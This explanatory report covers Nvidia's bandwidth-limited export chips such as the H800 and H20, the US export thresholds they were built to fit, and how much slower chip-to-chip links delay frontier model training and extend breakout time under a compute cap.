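# Nvidia's bandwidth-limited export chips and how far interconnect limits slow the training of frontier AI models

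## Why training needs fast links between chips, and what breakout time measures

Nvidia, the American company whose processors train most large AI models, made the H800 AI chip for the Chinese market. It slowed the chip's links to other chips to comply with US export rules, which aimed to hold back large-scale AI training in China. The Chinese developer DeepSeek still trained a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, on 2,048 H800s. How much do slow links delay the training of a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability), and would a limit on links cause much delay for a state that broke an international agreement to cap training?

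### What one GPU does, and why one is not enough

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a processor with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the same design suits multiplying large matrices, which is most of the computation in training a language model. The model consists of very many numbers, called parameters, arranged in matrices and stacked in layers.

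Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The GPUs take a batch of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and run it forward through the model's layers to predict each next token. They then work backward through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would have improved the prediction. They adjust the parameters and load the next batch.

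Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, about two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI models, gives this rule of thumb in its guide *Estimation*. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the rule gives 2.4 trillion FLOP per token, close to the 2.448 trillion that *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. An H100, the Nvidia chip on which the H800 is based, can do at most about 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At that rate, one H100 would need 78 years to train such a model on one trillion tokens, and frontier developers use many trillions.

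The model would not fit on one chip anyway. At two bytes per parameter, its 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes (GB), and an H100 has 80 GB of memory. Training also needs room for the gradients and for running averages used to compute the updates, which together take up more space than the parameters.

So the work has to be spread across many chips, and its speed then depends on how fast data moves as well as how fast each chip calculates. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates the time for any piece of work from the number of operations divided by the chip's speed, and the number of bytes moved divided by the bandwidth (data per second) of the path they take. One path runs between the chip's arithmetic units and its own memory, and its speed is the memory bandwidth. The other paths run to other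 chips.

### From the chip to the cluster

A training cluster has several layers, each slower than the one inside it. At the centre is the GPU with its memory. Eight GPUs usually share a server, or node, and communicate within it over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection. According to NVIDIA, each GPU in an eight-GPU H100 server can exchange data with any other at 900 GB per second (450 GB per second each way), however many are communicating at once, because four switch chips connect them all. Newer systems extend NVLink across a whole rack. Zhao and colleagues cite one that joins 72 GPUs at 900 GB per second each way.

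The inter-node network connects servers through InfiniBand or Ethernet, the two standard technologies for this. A common InfiniBand adapter carries 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second each way. The table compares these speeds with the H100's arithmetic speed, assuming one such adapter per GPU.

| Path | Speed per GPU | Operations an H100 could do while one byte moves |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's own memory | 3,350 GB/s | about 300 |
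| NVLink inside the node, one direction | 450 GB/s | about 2,200 |
| Inter-node network, one direction | 50 GB/s | about 19,800 |

The last column matters most. If a program has to send one byte for every 2,000 operations, the chip can still run at roughly nine tenths of its peak over NVLink. Over the inter-node network it runs at a tenth of its peak, because its arithmetic units are idle the rest of the time. Much of the skill in training large models is in putting the heaviest traffic on the fastest links.

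### Four ways to divide the work

*Data parallelism* divides the batch. Each copy of the model, held by one GPU or a group of GPUs, processes different text, and at the end of the step the copies average their gradients so that they all make the same update. This exchange happens only once per step, but the gradient is as large as the model. If 64 GPUs hold a copy of the 405-billion-parameter model, each GPU handles about 13 GB of gradients. Every number travels twice, once to be summed and once to return, so the exchange takes about half a second at 50 GB per second. The inter-node network is usually fast enough for this, since a developer can give each copy more text per step and so do more arithmetic between exchanges.

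*Tensor parallelism* splits individual matrices across GPUs, so each GPU computes a slice of every layer. The GPUs must combine their slices before the next stage can start, which takes several exchanges per layer in both the forward and backward passes, or hundreds per training step for a deep model. How To Scale Your Model works through the smallest case, one matrix multiplication shared between two chips. Each chip does half of the multiplications and then sends its partial sums to the other. The arithmetic grows with the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token) but the traffic does not, so above some minimum width the arithmetic takes longer than the transfer. Applying the same formula to the H100 gives a minimum of about 4,400 over NVLink and about 39,600 over the inter-node network. DeepSeek-V3 is about 7,000 wide. At that width, the transfer takes less time than the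 arithmetic over NVLink, but more than five times as long over the inter-node network. Splitting the work over eight chips is harder still, because each chip does less arithmetic but sends almost as much data. For this reason, developers normally keep tensor parallelism inside the node, and a slower NVLink affects it before other kinds of parallelism.

*Pipeline parallelism* divides the model's layers among groups of GPUs. One group might hold the first twenty layers and the next group the following twenty, and each group passes its results to the next. Data crosses only the boundaries between groups, once forward and once backward for each portion of the batch. At a width of 7,000 and two bytes per number, each crossing moves 14 kilobytes (KB) per token, which the inter-node network carries easily. The drawback is that the later groups sit idle until the first results arrive, and the first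 groups sit idle while the last ones finish.

*Expert parallelism* applies only to mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. In a "dense" model, every token passes through every parameter. In an MoE model, many layers contain a large number of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V2, an earlier DeepSeek model, has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion per token. Zhao and colleagues put its training compute at 155 billion operations per token, against 394 billion for a dense model with less than a third as many parameters.

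An MoE model does less arithmetic per token but sends more data, which is awkward for a cluster with slow links. The experts sit on different GPUs, and a token on any GPU may need an expert on any other. So in each MoE layer every GPU sends different data to every other GPU in its group, a step called an all-to-all, and a second all-to-all returns the results. The backward pass repeats both. When the group is larger than a node, much of this traffic has to travel between nodes. Zhao and colleagues calculate that sending each token to nine experts, at one byte per number going out and two coming back, takes 189 KB per token for one layer. With 32 tokens per GPU, the two exchanges take 121 microseconds at 50 GB per second and 6.7 microseconds at 900 GB per second. These are theoretical best-case times for a model answering users' requests. Training uses much larger batches, but the ratio between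 the two links is the same.

Large runs combine these methods, which involves trade-offs between memory, computation and communication. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many GPUs, describes how engineers can use less of one by using more of another, for instance by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. A developer short of bandwidth can partly compensate by doing more computation.

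### Utilization and training time

No large training run reaches its chips' advertised peak speed. Utilization is the number of useful operations a run performs per second divided by the chips' peak operations per second. How To Scale Your Model notes that even a single H100 usually reaches only 80–85% of its peak. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 30–50% for large distributed runs and attributes the gap partly to slow memory and network delays.

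Utilization links the hardware to the calendar. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who wanted to estimate how much computation published models had used, multiplied training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and the utilization. Solved for the time, their formula reads

T = C / (N × P × u)

where C is the computation the model needs, N the number of chips, P the peak speed of each and u the utilization.

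An interconnect limit, meaning any restriction on the bandwidth between chips, mainly affects u and leaves N and P unchanged. If the chips can calculate and communicate at the same time, a step lasts as long as the slower of the two. If they cannot, it lasts as long as both combined. With overlap, a slower link may therefore add no time, provided the transfers still finish before the arithmetic does. Once the transfers take longer than the arithmetic, training time grows almost in proportion to the cut in bandwidth. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* describes performance at cluster scale as a matter of hiding communication behind computation.

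*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) models an extreme case by comparing the training of a trillion-parameter model in a data centre on the ground with training on 8,000 satellites joined by links with much less bandwidth. On the ground, the network is not the bottleneck and utilization is about 50%. In orbit, performance falls by a factor of a hundred to a thousand, and utilization falls with it. These figures are calculated upper bounds, not measurements, and they assume that the developer does not adapt the training method to slow links.

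The slowdown factor k is the training time under an interconnect limit divided by the training time without it. If the model, the chips and their number stay the same, k is the ratio of the two utilizations, so a fall from 45% to 30% gives k = 1.5. Methods that send less data sometimes need more computation (C) to reach the same quality. A developer who redesigns a model to suit slow links may also end up with one that would train faster on fast links, and comparing it with the old design would then understate the slowdown. The fair comparison is between the best run possible with the limit and the best run possible without it.

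### Compute caps and breakout time

A compute cap is an agreed ceiling on the computation used to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement mechanisms, notes that negotiators can set the cap as a total, in FLOP, or as a processing speed, in FLOP per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says that limits on what a system can do would be preferable, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training, whereas operations are fairly easy to count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also use the size of a training run as a stand-in for its risk, and acknowledge that it is an imperfect measure.

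The commentary on the draft treaty estimates that a run of 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring would begin, would take around a week on 16 H100s. With 16-bit arithmetic, the formula gives 7.3 days at perfect utilization and 18 days at 40% utilization. The estimate does hold at about 50% utilization if the developer uses 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip performs roughly twice as fast. Anyone converting a compute cap into days therefore has to state the utilization they assume.

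Scher and Thiergart also discuss limiting interconnect as a way to enforce a cap. Chips would sit in groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and links out of it that are too slow for training but fast enough for answering users. Such a limit is useful only if removing it, or training despite it, would take a cheating state long enough for others to notice and respond.

Breakout time is a term from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) applies it to AI, where it means the time an actor would need for a particular prohibited activity, such as building a secret data centre or manufacturing chips. For a compute cap, it most naturally means the time from the decision to break the cap to a finished model above it. That time consists of preparation, such as gathering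 chips and adapting software, and the training time T. An interconnect limit multiplies only T by the slowdown factor k, so it adds (k − 1) × T to breakout time, plus any extra preparation it forces. For a three-month run, k = 1.1 adds nine days and k = 10 adds 27 months.

Breakout time also shrinks during an agreement because N and P keep growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it, with installed computing power doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier; two years in, it would need 5.74. Once this time falls below 6.89 months, in month 18.9 of the model, deterring a breakout takes more monitoring than the agreement is worth to the parties. The inputs are all assumptions, so the dates mean little by themselves, but the formula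 does imply that breakout time shrinks as computing power grows. By the same formula, if computing power doubles every six months, an interconnect limit with k = 2 offsets six months of growth in the cheating state's hardware, and one with k = 10 offsets about twenty months.

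## The US export thresholds and the chips built to fit them

Export rules can limit a chip's arithmetic speed, its memory or its links to other chips. Between 2022 and 2026 the US government tried several combinations of these limits. Nvidia twice responded to a new rule by designing chips just below its thresholds, so the text of each rule largely explains which part of the chip Nvidia weakened.

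### October 2022: computation and link speed together

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, created a new category of controlled chip in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wanted to restrict China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, intelligence work and surveillance. From 21 October 2022, exporters needed a licence to send these chips to China, and the Bureau would normally refuse one.

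A chip belonged to the category only if it met two thresholds. Its total transfer rate with other chips, counting both directions and excluding memory chips, had to be at least 600 GB/s. Its performance score, which is the number of operations per second in trillions multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. Multiplying by bits allows one threshold to cover different number formats. For example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both score 4,800.

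The thresholds closely match the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its NVLink runs at exactly 600 GB/s. Its successor, the H100, scores 15,824 and has links of 900 GB/s. The controls covered only chips that met both thresholds, so a chip with links below 600 GB/s was exempt however fast it calculated.

Nvidia therefore kept the processors and slowed the links. The A800, a version of the A100, appeared in November 2022 with NVLink cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. The H800, a version of the H100, followed in March 2023 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800's performance score remained more than three times the threshold.

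Nvidia may have limited the H800's NVLink bandwidth to 400 GB/s, well below the 600 GB/s threshold, because the rule counted all of a chip's inputs and outputs, not only NVLink. The H800 also has a PCIe connection, the standard link to the server's main processor and network cards, which carries 128 GB/s counting both directions and brings the total to 528 GB/s.

### One-way and two-way figures

Published figures for the H800's NVLink bandwidth range from 160 to 400 GB/s, mostly because sources count it differently. A link carries data in both directions at once, and Nvidia adds the two when it quotes NVLink speeds, while makers of network equipment quote only one. In each direction, the H800's NVLink is four times as fast as a 400-gigabit InfiniBand card, at 200 GB/s against 50 GB/s. Comparing Nvidia's 400 GB/s with the card's 50 GB/s would wrongly give a ratio of eight.

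DeepSeek's engineers use both the one-way and two-way bandwidth counts without labelling them. Zhao and colleagues write that Nvidia reduced the bandwidth from 900 to 400 GB/s, which must be the two-way count, since the H100's two-way figure is 900. A page later they use the one-way count, giving NVLink as 200 GB/s and describing it as about four times as fast as a 50 GB/s InfiniBand card. They also mention 160 GB/s, which is the speed they could actually achieve in one direction, 80% of the nominal figure. They apply the same discount to InfiniBand, counting 40 of its 50 GB/s as usable.

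The H800's NVLink runs at 400 GB/s counting both directions, or 200 GB/s each way. DeepSeek ran 2,048 of these chips and had every reason to know how fast the links were. A figure of about 300 GB/s, which matches neither count, circulated in the press in 2023. *Where the Chips Fall*, by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, repeats it. The paper gives the older A800 400 GB/s, which would make the H800's links slower even though the same threshold applied to both chips. The 300 GB/s figure may have come from a report that Nvidia had halved the speed, mistakenly applied to a chip with 600 GB/s links, but that is a guess.

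A 400 GB/s limit constrains a fast chip more than a slow one. In the time it takes to send one byte over NVLink, an A800 can do about 1,600 operations, compared with about 1,000 for an A100. An H800 can do about 4,900, compared with about 2,200 for an H100. To keep its processors busy, an H800 needs more than twice as much arithmetic per byte sent as an H100.

### What the threshold left alone

The H800 performed as well as the H100 on training calculations that stayed on one chip. It had the same speed at the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that AI training uses, and the same 80 GB of memory, with a bandwidth of 3,350 GB/s.

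The rule did not cover the inter-node network either. Network cards and switches are separate devices that do little arithmetic, and the Bureau later told a commenter that it had not meant the controls to apply to telecommunications equipment. DeepSeek could buy InfiniBand cards as fast as anyone else's. Zhao and colleagues report that each of their nodes had eight 400-gigabit cards, one per GPU, and say these compensated for the lost NVLink bandwidth. Nvidia's own H100 servers have the same number, so the cards compensated only in that DeepSeek relied on them more heavily. NVLink is nine times as fast as the network in each direction in an H100 node, and four times as fast in an H800 node.

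Nvidia made one other cut, to the H800's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI training does not. Zhao and colleagues attribute this cut, too, to regulatory compliance. The chip thresholds cannot have required it, because they counted whichever number format gave the highest score, and on the H100 that was never the 64-bit one. The likelier reason is a separate rule on supercomputers, which does count 64-bit operations.

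### October 2023: the link test goes

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced replacements for its 2022 thresholds on 17 October 2023 in a press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). It gave its reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which said it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Bureau did not name the chips or quantify "nearly comparable".

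The new rule has no link speed threshold. It keeps the performance score, now called total processing performance, and adds performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density measure, a manufacturer could split one controlled chip into several small ones, each below the performance limit, and sell the buyer more of them.

The strictest tier covers any chip that scores 4,800 or more, and any that scores at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covers less powerful chips that a well-funded developer could still use for large-scale training. These chips score from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or 1,600 or more with a density between 3.2 and 5.92. An exporter could send chips in the lower tier to China after notifying the Bureau, which gave itself 25 days to object. A score of 4,800 is still enough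 by itself to bring a chip under control, while a score of 1,600 does so only if the chip's density is high enough. Harithas and Schumacher describe the change more loosely as a cut in the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600, with density added as a further criterion.

In the same document, the Bureau mistakenly wrote that it was keeping the two-way transfer rate, an error that has confused some readers. It was replying to a commenter who wanted a clearer definition of that parameter. The thresholds it then set out contain no transfer rate, and the National Law Review's summary of the rule lists "interconnect bandwidth" as removed.

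With the link test gone, the A800 and H800 were judged on their scores of 4,992 and 15,824. The rule was to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia to stop exporting the H800 immediately, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington policy institute. By then the chip had been on sale for nearly seven months. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later warned chip companies that if they redesigned a product around a threshold, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

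### The H20: slow arithmetic, fast links

Nvidia still designed a chip to fit under the thresholds, the H20, which Chinese firms could buy from early 2024. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the lower tier began. A chip with that score would also have fallen in the lower tier if its density were 3.2 or more. The H20's density is about 2.9, because it uses a cut-down version of the H100's processor, which measures 814 square millimetres. The H20 therefore needed neither a licence nor a notification.

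The 2023 rule did not restrict links or memory, so Nvidia left the H20's NVLink at the full 900 GB/s and gave it 96 GB of memory that runs at 4,000 GB/s, faster than the H100's. The H20 is almost the reverse of the H800, with fast links but slow arithmetic. It does about 330 operations in the time it takes to send a byte over NVLink, so its links are rarely the bottleneck, but a developer would need nearly seven H20s to match the peak speed of one H800.

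This trade suits inference, which means running a finished model. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed. IFP, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the H20 about 20% ahead of the H100 at inference, and its memory bandwidth is also about 20% higher. Inference now matters to development as well, since developers use it to generate training data and to let models practise on problems. IFP counts roughly a million H20s in China by April 2025 and another 1.3 million on order. By then the Bureau had banned separate sales of the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, but the ban did not cover memory packaged with a processor.

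### 2025 and 2026: licences and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. In its filing to the US securities regulator, Nvidia said the requirement covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, on the grounds that Chinese buyers might use such chips in a supercomputer. The Bureau had dropped interconnect bandwidth as a test in 2023, and the new requirement restored it alongside memory bandwidth.

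The ban lasted three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from Chinese sales of the H20. The Chinese authorities then discouraged domestic companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, an H100 with larger and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. Under a Commerce Department rule of January 2026, officials review licence applications case by case, instead of almost always refusing them, for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both limits, with a score of 15,824 and bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The conditions include testing by an independent US laboratory and a cap on shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers. The rule does not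 limit link speed, so a Chinese developer with a licence gets NVLink at its full 900 GB/s.

| Chip | Peak computation (trillion 16-bit operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | When Nvidia could sell it to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2,039 | 600 | Until August 2022, when a government letter imposed a licence |
| A800 | 312 | 2,039 | 400 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
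| H100 | 989 | 3,350 | 900 | Never without a licence |
| H800 | 989 | 3,350 | 400 | March to October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 4,000 | 900 | Early 2024 to April 2025; with a licence since August 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 4,800 | 900 | Only with a licence; case-by-case review since January 2026 |

The A100 and A800 rows describe the versions with 80 GB of memory.

Chip limits do not stop a Chinese company from using unrestricted chips in another country. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau cited credible reports that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad, and it asked cloud providers what customer checks would be practical. Another Commerce Department rule, due on 16 November 2026, concerns data centres that serve Chinese firms.

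### The supercomputer rule

Since October 2022, a second control has applied alongside the chip thresholds. It restricts how buyers use chips, so it can cover chips that are otherwise free to export. An exporter needs a licence to send even fairly modest chips to China if it knows they will go into a supercomputer there. "Knows" includes being aware that this is highly probable and choosing not to find out. The control covers any processor that can do at least 8 trillion operations per second or whose links carry at least 150 GB/s. Both the H800 and the H20 far exceed these figures.

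The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet (roughly 1,200 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

IFP argued in April 2025 that the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 probably broke this rule. It says the H800s were sold legally, so the alleged violation is in how DeepSeek assembled them. IFP works through the numbers for the H20 but not for DeepSeek's cluster. It assumes each H20 performs 74 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so 2,703 of them would reach 200 petaflops. At four servers to a rack, they would occupy about 15,300 cubic feet including the aisles, well within the limit.

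The same method easily supports IFP's claim for the H800. The chip's equivalent speed is about 494 trillion operations per second, so about 405 H800s would be enough to reach the threshold. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s total roughly 1,000 petaflops and would fill 64 racks, fewer than the 85 in IFP's example.

The result, however, depends on which 32-bit speed is used. IFP's figure of 74 trillion operations per second is for TF32, an Nvidia format for matrix multiplication that has the range of a 32-bit number but keeps fewer digits. IFP lists the H20's ordinary 32-bit speed as 44 trillion. The H100's ordinary 32-bit speed, and so presumably the H800's, is about 67 trillion, which gives 137 petaflops for 2,048 chips, below the threshold. The definition refers to "single-precision (32-bit)" petaflops and does not mention TF32. DeepSeek's cluster was about five times over the limit if TF32 counts,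 and under it otherwise. Even if the cluster was over the limit, the seller broke the law only if it knew what the buyer was building.

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, appears to have trained a model called Hunyuan-Large on H20s, using about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. On 2,700 H20s, the most that IFP's reading of the rule allows, the formula for training time gives about 112 days at 90% utilization and 253 days at 40%. IFP thinks it unlikely that Tencent waited that long, and infers that it used a larger cluster. The inference is reasonable but far from proven, because Tencent has not published the training time, and the instructions that mention H20s cover only fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model.

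The April 2025 licence requirement lends some support to IFP's general worry. In a note added to its piece, IFP says the government told Nvidia that H20 exports violate the supercomputer rule. Nvidia's filing refers only to a risk that the chips could be used in a supercomputer. Neither the note nor the filing concerns DeepSeek's cluster.

Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" the company installed just over two thousand. They do not say which constraints, though the October 2023 ban on H800 sales would be enough to explain the smaller number.

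### Was the interconnect threshold a mistake?

Harithas and Schumacher conclude that the Bureau "overemphasized interconnect speed" in 2022. They argue that Chinese developers could use large numbers of weaker chips, and that manufacturers could understate link speeds or sell chips whose speeds the buyer could raise later.

The legal text supports only part of this. The 2022 threshold applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" links of 600 GB/s, so it already covered any chip that a buyer could reset to full speed. The Bureau did rely on the highest speed that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. A dishonest manufacturer could have exploited that, but nothing suggests that Nvidia did. DeepSeek got about 160 GB/s each way out of a nominal 200, as one would expect if the chip's links really were slow. Nvidia complied with the rule, and the chip was still good enough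 to train a strong model.

Buying more chips compensates for slow arithmetic better than for slow links, because more chips have to exchange more data. It worked here because the export rule did not restrict the network between nodes, so a developer willing to rewrite its software could move the additional traffic there.

The threshold had a sensible purpose. Harithas and Schumacher explain that the government saw AI capability as coming from fast chips and the ability to connect many of them, and wanted to block only the most advanced products while American companies kept selling the rest. A test of link speed separates the two groups fairly well. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scores over 4,800 but has no NVLink, so the 2022 rule did not cover it. When the Bureau dropped the link test, it needed other ways to tell a games card from a data-centre chip. It exempted chips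 scoring below 4,800 if their makers do not design or market them for data centres, and it allowed faster consumer chips into China after notification. Both provisions rely on how a manufacturer presents its product, which is easier to change than link speed.

A fixed limit on links would also have become stricter as chips got faster. Nvidia could have kept the H800's 400 GB/s on a chip with two and a half times the arithmetic, but that chip would do more than 12,000 operations for every byte it sent over NVLink, compared with 4,900 for the H800 and 19,800 for an H100 sending data over the ordinary network. Within a generation or two, NVLink on the chips sold to Chinese buyers would have been little faster, relative to their arithmetic, than the ordinary network connections on everyone else's. The Bureau abandoned the test after a year, before this could happen.

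IFP argues that DeepSeek was able to train its models on American chips mainly because the government took too long to restrict them, rather than because the controls were badly designed. It thinks Chinese firms would probably have developed powerful models much faster with full access to the best chips. It quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. His remark is evidence that chip controls hurt, but it was about bans rather than the export-compliant chips companies could still buy, so it does not show how much of the harm came from slow links.

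The weakest point of the 2022 rule was probably that it restricted a chip only if it reached both thresholds. A chip could have unlimited arithmetic and memory as long as its links stayed under 600 GB/s, which was a high limit. Even at 400 GB/s, the H800's NVLink was four times as fast as the network outside the node. To remove NVLink's advantage over an ordinary InfiniBand card, the limit would have had to be about 100 GB/s, counting both directions.

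## What a slower link costs in one training step

A transfer over the H800's NVLink takes 2.25 times as long as one over the H100's, because the link carries 200 GB/s each way instead of 450. Training slows by a smaller factor because the chips spend much of each step on arithmetic, which the export rule left at full speed. The size of the slowdown depends on how much data the chips exchange per operation and whether they can calculate while the data is moving.

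### The sum or the maximum

If arithmetic and data transfer don't overlap, a training step takes T_math + T_comms, the sum of their times. If they overlap perfectly, the step takes only as long as the longer of the two. A real step falls between these limits, which How To Scale Your Model notes are never more than a factor of two apart.

Replacing H100s with H800s stretches only T_comms. Let r be the transfer time divided by the arithmetic time on the H100. The slowdown factor k is then

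- without overlap: k = (1 + 2.25r) / (1 + r)
- with perfect overlap: k = max(1, 2.25r) / max(1, r)

If transfers on the H100 take a fifth as long as the arithmetic (r = 0.2), a training step takes 21% longer on the H800 without overlap and the same time with perfect overlap. With perfect overlap, the two chips stay equally fast until r reaches 0.44, and above r = 1 the H800 takes 2.25 times as long. Overlap shortens the step on both chips, but when r is above about two thirds, it shortens the H100's step by a larger proportion and so increases the H800's relative slowdown.

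Large workloads overlap only part of their communication with computation. *MAD Max Beyond Single-Node* (Hsia, Golden and colleagues, 2023) found that 14–32% of GPU hours in Meta's data centres went on communication with no computation running alongside. If only that waiting took 2.25 times as long, the jobs would take 18–40% longer. This is a crude guide to the H800. Some of the waiting was presumably for the network between servers, which the export rule did not slow, but a slower NVLink would also make GPUs wait for some transfers that had previously finished during computation.

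### One layer of a 405-billion-parameter model

A dense model with the shape of Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and represents each token as 16,384 numbers. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the eight GPUs in one node.

Training takes 2,448 billion operations per token, according to Zhao and colleagues, and the forward pass accounts for a third of them, or 816 billion. Split across 126 layers and eight GPUs, that is 0.81 billion operations per GPU for each token and layer. If each GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its peak, this work takes 2.02 microseconds.

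Each layer has two halves: attention, in which tokens draw information from one another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. After each half, every GPU holds a partial sum of the output and needs the total, which it gets through an exchange called an all-reduce. The output is 16,384 numbers of two bytes each, or 32.8 KB per token. The GPUs split it into eight pieces, and each GPU adds up one of them. Each GPU sends the other seven the pieces they are adding up, then sends its own finished piece to all seven. It therefore sends 2 × 7/8 × 32.8 = 57.3 KB per token in each all-reduce, or 114.7 KB for the layer's two all-reduces.

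At 450 GB/s that traffic takes 0.25 microseconds, and at 200 GB/s it takes 0.57. Without overlap, the H100 needs 2.28 microseconds per token and layer and the H800 needs 2.60, so the forward pass slows by 14%. With perfect overlap both chips need 2.02 microseconds, so the slower link adds no time. The number of tokens in the batch doesn't change the slowdown, because it multiplies the arithmetic and the traffic equally.

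A whole training step slows by about 10%, less than the 14% for the forward pass alone. The backward pass does twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass but needs the same two all-reduces, so it slows by only 7%.

### How far the assumptions move the answer

The estimate depends most on the effective speed, which is the number of operations a GPU completes per second while it is calculating. When the GPU calculates faster, transfers take up a larger share of the step. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds, assuming that calculation and transfers don't overlap.

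| Effective speed (trillion operations/s) | Forward pass on H100 (microseconds) | Forward pass on H800 (microseconds) | Forward pass slower by | Whole step slower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.30 | 4.62 | 7% | 5% |
| 400 | 2.28 | 2.60 | 14% | 10% |
| 600 | 1.60 | 1.92 | 20% | 14% |
| 800 | 1.27 | 1.59 | 25% | 18% |
| 989 (16-bit peak) | 1.07 | 1.39 | 30% | 21% |

The figure of 400 trillion is in line with the 30–50% utilization typical of large runs. But utilization already includes the time a chip spends waiting for data, so the chip must run faster than that while it is calculating, and using 400 trillion as the speed of the arithmetic counts some of the waiting twice. A single H100 usually reaches 80–85% of its peak on large matrix multiplications, though a full model also contains less efficient operations. The rows for 600 and 800 are probably more accurate, and they imply that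 the slower link slows a whole step by 14–18% if communication and calculation don't overlap.

With perfect overlap, the H800's slower link would add no time in any row, but it would with 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip performs twice as fast. At 1,600 trillion operations per second, the forward pass needs 0.51 microseconds of arithmetic per token and layer, while the transfers take 0.57 on an H800 if the GPUs still exchange 16-bit numbers. The forward pass then slows by 13% even with perfect overlap. A developer who speeds up the arithmetic on an export-compliant chip therefore has to reduce the traffic too.

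The example also assumes both links run at their advertised speeds. *How to Think About GPUs*, the same textbook's chapter on Nvidia hardware, reports that it is hard to get more than 370 GB/s out of an H100's NVLink, and DeepSeek got about 160 GB/s out of the H800's. At those speeds, the forward pass slows by 17% instead of 14%. Nvidia's switches can also add up the partial sums, so each GPU sends its data only once. In theory this nearly halves the traffic, but in practice it raises bandwidth by only about 30%. If it helped the H800 as much, the forward slowdown would fall to 11%.

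The slowdown is harder to predict for small exchanges. On an H100 node, an all-reduce of 58 MB, about 1,800 tokens' worth in the example, runs at only about 150 GB/s. If that low speed comes from a fixed delay in starting each exchange, the H800 would have the same delay, and its slower link would slow the exchange by a smaller proportion.

Experiments on the unrestricted A100 and H100 support the general point that utilization falls when link speed lags behind arithmetic speed. The H100 can do 2.1 times as many operations per byte sent over NVLink as the A100, close to the 2.25-fold increase from the H100 to the H800. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) found that utilization fell from 59.67% on the A100 to 40.77% on the H100, with the work divided in the best way for each chip. The paper attributes the fall to a 12.83% increase in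 exposed communication, which is transfer time that does not overlap with arithmetic.

That does not mean an H800 would lose a further third of its utilization. Memory bandwidth also grew more slowly than arithmetic speed from the A100 to the H100, whereas the H800 kept the H100's memory. The H100 still performed about 2.2 times as many useful operations per second as the A100.

### Tensor parallelism suffers most

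Tensor parallelism sends all of its traffic over NVLink, and the transfers are hard to overlap with computation because each calculation normally waits for the exchange before it. DeepSeek avoided the method when training V3 because, according to Zhao and colleagues, it is inefficient over the reduced NVLink. DeepSeek still uses it selectively for inference, where it shortens the wait for each token.

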